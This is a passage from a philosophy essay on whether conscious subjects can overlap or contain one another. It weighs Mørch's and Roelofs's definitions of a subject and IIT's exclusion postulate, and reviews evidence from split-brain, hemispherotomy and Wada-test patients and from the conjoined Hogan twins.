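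Mørch's own argument builds on a 2018 paper by Gregory Miller and depends on what a subject of experience is. Descartes thought that a subject is distinct from the experiences it has or contains. Two such subjects could share some experiences without noticing each other, because knowing about an experience doesn't reveal who else is having it. Mørch finds no contradiction in this. But she agrees with Hume that people never observe a subject apart from their experiences, and she thinks we can explain why a person's experiences belong together without assuming such a subject.

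Hume's alternative is that a subject is just a bundle of experiences. Something has to distinguish one person's bundle from a random collection of different people's experiences, so Mørch sets two conditions for a bundle to be a subject:

1. Every experience in the bundle is unified with all the others in it.
2. No experience in the bundle is unified with anything outside it.

Suppose the cry of a seagull, the sight of a boat and a slight headache together make up a subject. The first condition then implies that the cry is unified with the headache. If the cry and the sight of the boat also make up a smaller subject, the second condition implies that the cry isn't unified with the headache. So the two subjects can't both exist.

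The same reasoning rules out any overlap. Suppose that two subjects share an experience *x*, and that another experience *y* belongs only to the first subject. Then *x* and *y* are unified, because both belong to the first subject, but also not unified, because only *x* belongs to the second.

Miller himself thought the cry and the boat might be unified without the headache for one subject, and unified with it for another. Mørch answers that this makes sense only if subjects are more than their experiences, which the bundle view denies. One could also propose a different kind of unity for each subject, but people are acquainted with only one kind, and Mørch sees no reason to invent another just to make overlap possible.

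Mørch's second condition is stronger than her argument supports. She points out that if the headache is unified with both the cry and the boat, the real subject includes all three. This supports only a weaker condition, that a subject can't leave out an experience that is unified with everything in it. The difference matters if the boat is unified with both the cry and the headache, but the cry and the headache aren't unified with each other. These experiences would then have no subject on Mørch's definition, because every possible set breaks one of her conditions. With the weaker condition, there would be two overlapping subjects who both see the boat, though one subject still couldn't lie wholly inside another.

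Mørch would say that experiences can't form such a pattern. She concludes, for example, that a person with a divided brain has either one unified consciousness or two completely separate ones. But her argument for the definition doesn't establish this, so her case against nesting is stronger than her case against overlap in general.

### Roelofs's rival definition

Roelofs drops the second condition, so that any set of experiences unified with each other is a subject. Someone's visual experiences would make up a subject, and so would those experiences minus one "pixel", or her hunger together with a single sound. Roelofs makes this less strange by allowing that such subjects may not be people or have coherent psychologies. They are subjects only in the minimal sense of having a point of view.

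Mørch argues for her definition from what she can conceive. She can't conceive of a set of experiences, unified with each other and with nothing else, that has no subject, but she can easily conceive of her visual experiences, which are also unified with her thoughts and sensations, without a separate subject who has only the visual ones. She doesn't reject the rival definition just because it implies many subjects, since that would beg the question.

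The comparison supports her claim that meeting both conditions is enough to make something a subject, but it doesn't show that every subject must meet both. Being able to conceive of a person's visual experiences without a smaller subject shows at most that unity doesn't guarantee one. Roelofs can also reply that we wouldn't notice the smaller subject when imagining our own experience, because all its experiences would also be ours.

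Mørch's step from experiences to brains is a more serious problem. She argues that if a unified experience can't contain another, a conscious system can't have conscious parts. But Roelofs's parasite example shows that a conscious being could have a conscious part without sharing any experiences with it. An anthead might admire a sunset while an insect in its head was hungry. No experience would then belong to two subjects, so Mørch's definition wouldn't be violated. Mørch noticed a gap between IIT's claim about experience and its ban on overlapping systems, and her own argument seems to have a similar gap.

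The gap is smaller for a brain and the same brain minus one neuron. If a pattern of activity in their common neurons is the experience of red, it is hard to see how it could be two experiences of red. A defender of overlap could still say that each system has its own copy of the experience. Mørch suggests something like this for conjoined twins, who she thinks could have matching experiences but not the same one. But if every overlapping system has a separate copy of each pain, Roelofs and Sebo's answer to Simon no longer works, because there would be trillions of pains as well as trillions of subjects. So a defender of overlap has to choose between shared experiences, which Mørch says are impossible, and copies, which make Simon's moral objection much harder to answer.

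If Mørch is right, the ban applies to every theory of consciousness, not just IIT. Supporters of global workspace theory, for example, would need something like a rule that only the largest workspace is conscious. The ban would also rule out the view, held by some philosophers, that the universe has a single mind that includes everyone else's. Human minds might instead be holes in the cosmic mind, a view Mørch calls "Swiss cheese" cosmopsychism, or they might grow out of it without being parts of it.

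The case for a complete ban on one conscious being containing another is therefore weak. Putnam gave no argument for one, and neither the definite borders of experience nor Occam's razor supports it. Mørch has a good argument that one subject can't be a mere subset of another's experiences, at least if subjects are bundles of experiences. Her argument makes it harder to accept that every head contains trillions of minds, but it doesn't show that a person who joined a larger conscious system would have to lose her own experience.

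### If the parts fuse

On the fusion view, which William Seager and Mørch have both defended, a person who became part of a larger conscious being would lose their own consciousness. The view is a response to the combination problem, the question of how the simple experiences that panpsychists attribute to particles could produce a complex human experience. On this view, the simple experiences blend into a single experience that replaces them. If they continued alongside it, they would already be the inner nature of all the brain's physical activity, and the larger experience would have no effects of its own.

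Mørch (2018) explains in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism* that things that fuse stop being conscious as wholes but remain parts of something conscious. So if a person fused with a larger system, the experience in her brain wouldn't disappear as it would if she died, but there would no longer be anything it was like to be her in particular.

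Defenders of the fusion view have to identify a physical sign of fusion. Seager points to quantum entanglement and black hole formation. In both, he says, things lose their individuality and a single new thing without parts replaces them. Mørch replies that nothing like this seems to happen in the brain, so she looks to integrated information instead. She regards IIT as a kind of fusion view.

Combining IIT with Mørch's view creates a problem. Suppose a silicon brain matches a biological one at the level of neurons but not atoms. According to IIT, if integrated information is highest at the level of neurons, the two brains have the same experience. Yet their atoms behave differently, and on Mørch's view, how a thing behaves depends on what it is in itself, which is experience. The atoms' own simple experiences could explain the difference if they still existed. But if they have fused into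 one experience per brain, and that experience is the same in both, no difference in experience remains to explain it.

Allowing conscious systems to overlap would solve this problem, since silicon atoms and carbon atoms could have different experiences inside brains that felt the same. Mørch considers this solution but thinks that dropping the exclusion postulate would give up too much of IIT. She instead proposes modifying either that postulate or the way IIT selects the level at which a system is conscious.

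An anaesthetised brain still has some integrated information. On the fusion view, Mørch suggests, the brain's unified experience ends when its integrated information falls below that of groups of neurons inside it, or of single neurons. Those parts would then become conscious in their own right, each much less so than the whole brain was. This is a prediction, because nobody has measured whether integrated information falls that far.

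If the parts are whole brains, they get back much more. Imagine that surgeons fuse two people's brains into one conscious system for an hour and then separate them. Each brain again has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it, so each is conscious as a whole. The law of fusion would produce new experiences from the state each brain was in at separation, since the two people's earlier experiences didn't continue during the fusion. Like the people in the grid, both might remember the hour clearly even though neither had experienced it as a separate subject.

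## What do divided, joined and disconnected brains show?

Surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, put one hemisphere to sleep while the other stayed awake, and left a hemisphere alive in the skull with almost no connections to anything else. No surgeon has fused two people's brains, even for an hour, but a pair of twins was born with a bridge of tissue between theirs. These cases are less clear-cut than the thought experiments, and most of the studies involve only a few people.

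### The word and the drawing

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere processes sight from the opposite half of the visual field and touch from the opposite hand, which it also controls. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere and test the other.

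*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic result. The word "hot" appears on the patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog", but he draws a fire when asked to use his left hand to draw what he saw, and he never reports a hot dog.

*Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why he had drawn it. In another experiment, Joe saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like two people playing a game, but Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the game helped him find the word. The review's authors disagree with one another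 about what such results mean.

Outside the laboratory, people with split brains behave much like anyone else and say that they feel unchanged. The review takes this as a reason to doubt that they have a conscious but mute right hemisphere, since it would probably have made itself known by now. That inference seems hasty, because a right hemisphere that shares a body and a past with the left might have little to complain about and would be unable to put a complaint into words.

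### Answering with either hand

The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, using either hand or words. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at finding the correct name for pictures on the right, whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. The classic account implies that his performance should also have depended on how he answered.

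Pinto's team concluded that a split brain has divided perception but undivided consciousness. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later paper by Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), defends the similar view that automatic processes are split and conscious ones remain unified.

There are at least three ways to explain how patients manage this. Connections below the cortex, which the surgeons leave intact, may carry some information across. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres may cue each other through behaviour, for example when one makes a tiny eye or face movement that the other detects. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) favour this last explanation, which doesn't require a single conscious agent. Cueing works best when there are few possible answers, and a small eye movement could easily indicate where something appeared. It is harder to see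 how cueing could explain some older results that de Haan and colleagues describe. For example, patients can judge whether a tilted line on the left would join up with one on the right if both were extended.

Even if patients' actions are unified, their experience may not be. Two conscious agents could coordinate what one body does, or a single agent could have experiences that don't fit together, like a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. According to the review, there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which is right.

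### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them. In the fourth, a 28-year-old man called BT, they had left about a centimetre at the back, for technical reasons. The tests compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that needed both. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or on the other.

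| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locate a touch on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name objects held in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name objects held in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

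TJ, whose corpus callosum was completely cut, said she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although that hand could locate touches perfectly. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange them in a square, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

BT had no such trouble. Bekir's team had expected him to pass only the visual tests, because the back of the corpus callosum mainly connects visual areas.

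Brain scans show the same contrast. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Tyler Santander and colleagues measured how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together in this new group of patients. Bekir and colleagues, who discuss these results, say BT's brain resembled those of healthy people, while the brains of patients with complete cuts did not. Volz says in a conference abstract that the usual pattern survived even when less than a centimetre of fibres remained.

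The patients with complete cuts also had their connections below the cortex, so those connections alone don't seem to be enough. A simulation presented at a meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) supports this. The connections below the cortex may still have some effect, though. De Haan and colleagues mention a patient who had no major connections left between the two sides of the cortex, yet at least two pairs of matching regions were still correlated to a normal degree.

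Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto's, and the touch results do. But the visual task didn't test Pinto's claim that patients can use either hand to indicate where something is, because patients had to count fingers and answer aloud, and nobody asked them to respond with the left hand.

### Is there a threshold?

Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a minimum number of fibres below which the hemispheres can't work together. A few earlier patients who also kept only the back of the corpus callosum did have difficulties, and one of them may have had a smaller remnant than BT, which would fit this suggestion. But some of them were tested within six months of surgery, while BT was first tested almost six years after his. His brain may have slowly adapted to send all kinds of information through the remaining fibres. If so, the minimum is what a brain needs to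 recover, and we can infer little from it about what would happen to someone's experience at the moment a surgeon cut one more fibre.

The tests could also make a gradual change look sudden. Saying which of five fingers was touched takes very little information, so a narrow connection might carry it as well as a wide one. The difference between success and failure was also sometimes small. BT named four of five objects in his left hand, which counted as a success, while NR named three, which didn't.

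A university press release, Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, announced that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The studies found that BT's hemispheres share information and that their activity is coordinated. This doesn't settle whether he has one stream of experience, and the answer could depend on the theory. In IIT, a centimetre of fibres between two hemispheres looks like the kind of weak point that keeps φs low. Although nobody has done the calculation, each hemisphere could then have a higher φs than the whole cortex, which would give BT two streams of experience despite his perfect scores.

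### How many streams?

Philosophers have interpreted the split-brain results in several ways. The most natural interpretation of the word and the drawing is that there are two streams of experience, one containing "hot" and the other "dog". The main difficulty for this interpretation is explaining why the patient otherwise seems to be one person.

On another reading, the patient has one stream of consciousness but has trouble comparing or naming some of what he sees. This fits Pinto's results better than it fits TJ's insistence that she felt nothing. De Haan and colleagues suggest that "nothing" may sometimes mean that a patient detected something but couldn't identify it. TJ's touch results are hard to explain that way, because she also failed to show with one hand where somebody had touched the other.

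Experience might also be partly shared. Suppose that hunger depends on structures below the cortex that both hemispheres use. The patient's hunger could then be unified with the sight of "hot" and with the sight of "dog", although the two sights were not unified with each other. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, notes that this denies that unity is transitive, since A could be unified with B, and B with C, without A being unified with C. Mørch's definition of a subject rules this out.

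Tim Bayne has defended a version of the one-stream view on which consciousness switches between the hemispheres. Only one hemisphere supports experience at any moment, depending on what the patient is attending to. This would preserve the thesis that all of a subject's experiences at a time are unified. It would also mean that experience in each hemisphere flickers during an ordinary day, without any further intervention on the brain.

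Some evidence fits the idea that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. In an experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe, patients saw a face made of two halves from different people. They mostly went by the right half when naming the face but by the left half when finding a matching picture, whichever hand they used. Perhaps each task engaged a different hemisphere. But a patient who judges whether two lines would meet needs information from both sides at once, which switching can't explain unless some information also crosses between the hemispheres. The results with faces are also compatible with two streams that take turns controlling the body, and an experimenter who observes only behaviour can't tell whether the hemisphere that isn't in control feels anything.

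### Cortex with no way in or out

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a more drastic operation, hemispherotomy. They disconnect all or much of a diseased hemisphere from the other hemisphere and from the structures below it, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. In the older operation, hemispherectomy, they remove it. The patients are conscious afterwards, so one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

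The isolated hemisphere is harder to assess because it can't move anything or speak, and it receives no sensory input except smell in some patients. In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with experiences, such as dreams, that no one else could learn about. Other candidates are organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and brains kept alive outside the body.

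All three helped write a study that looked for signs of this, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. It used electrical recordings from the scalps of ten awake children, made before surgery and between seven months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of the brain in the other three.

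Slow electrical waves in the brain are stronger than fast ones, and the difference grows in deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues measured how steeply the power of the waves falls as their frequency rises. If power is proportional to *f*<sup>β</sup>, where *f* is the frequency, β is the spectral exponent. Doubling the frequency halves the power when β is −1 and cuts it to an eighth when β is −3. In earlier research, the exponent distinguished waking from deep sleep, anaesthesia and the vegetative state. It also correctly indicated consciousness in people who couldn't respond, such as those dreaming under ketamine.

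After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Its average fell between the averages for the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep in 44 healthy children. The other hemisphere still looked awake. But the isolated cortex wasn't simply asleep, because its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep, and it had no spindles, which are brief bursts that come from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

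Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the isolated cortex probably has little or no awareness. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region that is active in a different way. Activity in the diseased cortex was also slightly slower than on the healthy side even before surgery.

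Studies of blood flow give more support to islands of awareness. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found that the isolated hemisphere still had organised networks, in a pattern like that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse, these regions still worked together, although the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker. Two patients had also been scanned before surgery, and in both, the single network had split into two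 afterwards.

Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can survive in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma. They also note that it can break down when people on psychedelic drugs are having vivid experiences, which makes even its necessity doubtful. The electrical evidence therefore seems better, though neither kind of evidence would convince someone who doubted that findings from whole brains apply to half a brain.

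The waking hemisphere also lost its connections to the other side, but its activity didn't slow down significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex changed mainly because it lost the input from below that normally keeps the cortex awake. If experience did end there, it ended because the tissue itself changed, as happens when someone suffocates. These patients provide no evidence that experience can end merely because of how one system compares with another.

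### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. Cochrane collects what television documentaries and newspapers have reported about them:

- With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see. Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees.
- Krista dislikes the taste of food that Tatiana is eating, and tries to stop her from putting ketchup on it.
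- Each can tell when and where somebody touches the other.
- Both seem able to move Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg.
- They say that they talk to each other in their heads.

When Cochrane wrote, no scientist had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins, and he warns that documentaries tend to show the most entertaining moments. Some of the claims would be easy to test. For example, the twins could silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same time, which would be very hard to coordinate through small secret movements.

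If the reports are right, information passes between the twins' brains. The twins could still have one stream of experience, two separate streams, or two that share some experiences. Cochrane thinks a single stream is unlikely because the twins have different preferences and one can sleep while the other is awake. These differences aren't decisive, but each twin also seems to feel that she can move some limbs that her sister can't, and it would be far-fetched to explain this as one person with two personalities.

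It is much harder to decide whether the girls share experiences, because they would say the same things either way. When somebody strokes Krista's cheek, there may be one feeling that belongs to both girls, or two similar feelings, one in each brain, as Mørch suggests for conjoined twins.

One objection to the idea that two minds can share an experience is that each experience depends too much on the others around it. Cochrane answers with a musical example. One twin might hear the note D with an F sharp while the other hears the same D with an F natural. The chords would sound different, but each twin could still pick out the D, so it has a quality of its own that both could share. He accepts that one experience can't appear in two conflicting ways. A possible conflict arose when Tatiana landed on her buttock in a sledging accident, and Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but that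 it hadn't hurt her. The twins may have shared the sensation but not its unpleasantness, since researchers associate the two with different brain processes.

Cochrane's main argument is that the brain processes conscious content locally. If a feeling depends on activity in one place, and both twins have access to that activity, it is more natural to say that they share one feeling than that they have two. He concludes that the twins most likely share some experiences.

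Whether the girls share one feeling or have two depends on where the activity that produces it occurs. The thalamus passes on signals from most of the senses before the cortex has finished processing them. If a signal from Krista's cheek reaches both girls' cortexes through the bridge, and the feeling arises in the cortex, then the same principle implies that there are two feelings in two places. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know which activity produces the feeling and whether it happens once or twice. Evidence of a single shared feeling would be a serious problem for IIT, because two conscious systems would presumably share the units that produced it, which the exclusion postulate forbids.

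### Who notices when a hemisphere is gone?

Blackmon thinks that ordinary patients already provide evidence for overlap. His argument about people who have lost a hemisphere can be put like this:

1. After surgeons remove a patient's left hemisphere, the patient is conscious because of the right hemisphere, perhaps together with structures below the cortex.
2. That tissue was already there before the operation and was working in much the same way.
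3. Whether something is conscious depends only on what it is like in itself.
4. So the right hemisphere was already conscious before the operation.
5. The whole brain was conscious then too, so two conscious systems overlapped.

Someone who accepts exclusion will reject the third step, as IIT's supporters have to do anyway. They can also question the second, because a hemisphere that suddenly loses the other one receives very different signals. Blackmon therefore argues for the conclusion from what people notice, which doesn't rely on the third step.

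Before some brain operations, doctors use the Wada test, anaesthetising one hemisphere at a time to locate the patient's language and memory. One patient wrote on an internet forum that when the left hemisphere went to sleep, it felt as though every word was on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon argues that the left hemisphere can't have noticed this loss, because it was asleep. If the right hemisphere noticed it, and if noticing a loss requires having experienced what was lost, then the right hemisphere must have been conscious before the anaesthetic. He makes the same point about the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who realised during a stroke that she could no longer tell the writing on a business card from its background.

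A defender of exclusion can answer that the conscious system changes size. While both hemispheres are awake, it includes the whole cortex. When the left hemisphere falls asleep, the system shrinks into the right one, and when the left wakes up, the system expands again. This fits IIT, because Tononi has said that the conscious part of the cortex can move.

Blackmon objects that the right hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be the whole cortex. The second option isn't as strange as he suggests. The person was conscious before and during the test, and the right hemisphere may have stored traces of the person's experiences. A memory of being able to name things is then true of the person, even if the right hemisphere had no experience of its own at the time. Blackmon allows that on the overlap view, too, a brain region might remember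 what it was like to be another region.

He also thinks that following the survivor creates too many short-lived conscious systems. A magnetic pulse can disable part of someone's cortex for a few milliseconds, and a new system would have to appear and disappear in that time. But IIT's supporters already accept that the border of a conscious system can change quickly, and they needn't say that each change creates a new person. Overlap also implies far more conscious systems at every moment than following the survivor does.

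### Why the patients can't settle it

Blackmon says that tests have substantially confirmed a prediction of the overlap view. If the right hemisphere was conscious all along, patients should notice that they have lost something, and some do. If it had only just become conscious, he would expect them to act as if they had woken up with no memories.

But exclusion doesn't predict that. What a patient notices and says depends on which neurons are working and what they have stored. The two views differ only about which sets of neurons had experiences before the anaesthetic. Wada patients also usually give their full accounts after both hemispheres have recovered, so those accounts come from the whole brain, not from the right hemisphere alone.

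A healthy person also can't refute overlap by looking inward and finding only one mind. Blackmon points out that if a brain contained many overlapping minds, each might look inward, find only itself and conclude that it was alone. Because these minds would share one mouth, the person would still speak as "I".

A person with a split brain can give two different answers to one question, one in words and one with the left hand. This shows that some information has failed to cross between the hemispheres, but it doesn't tell us how many subjects there are. A single subject could have trouble combining its information, and two subjects could consistently agree with each other.

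Sleep may also be an inconclusive test of IIT without exclusion, which implies that some experience continues all night. In a survey cited by Colombo and colleagues, about 70 percent of reports from the deepest stage of sleep were of no experience at all, but as Mørch suggests, the sleepers may have been dimly conscious and forgotten it. An isolated hemisphere with slow waves might be dimly conscious too, and it can't be woken to give a report.
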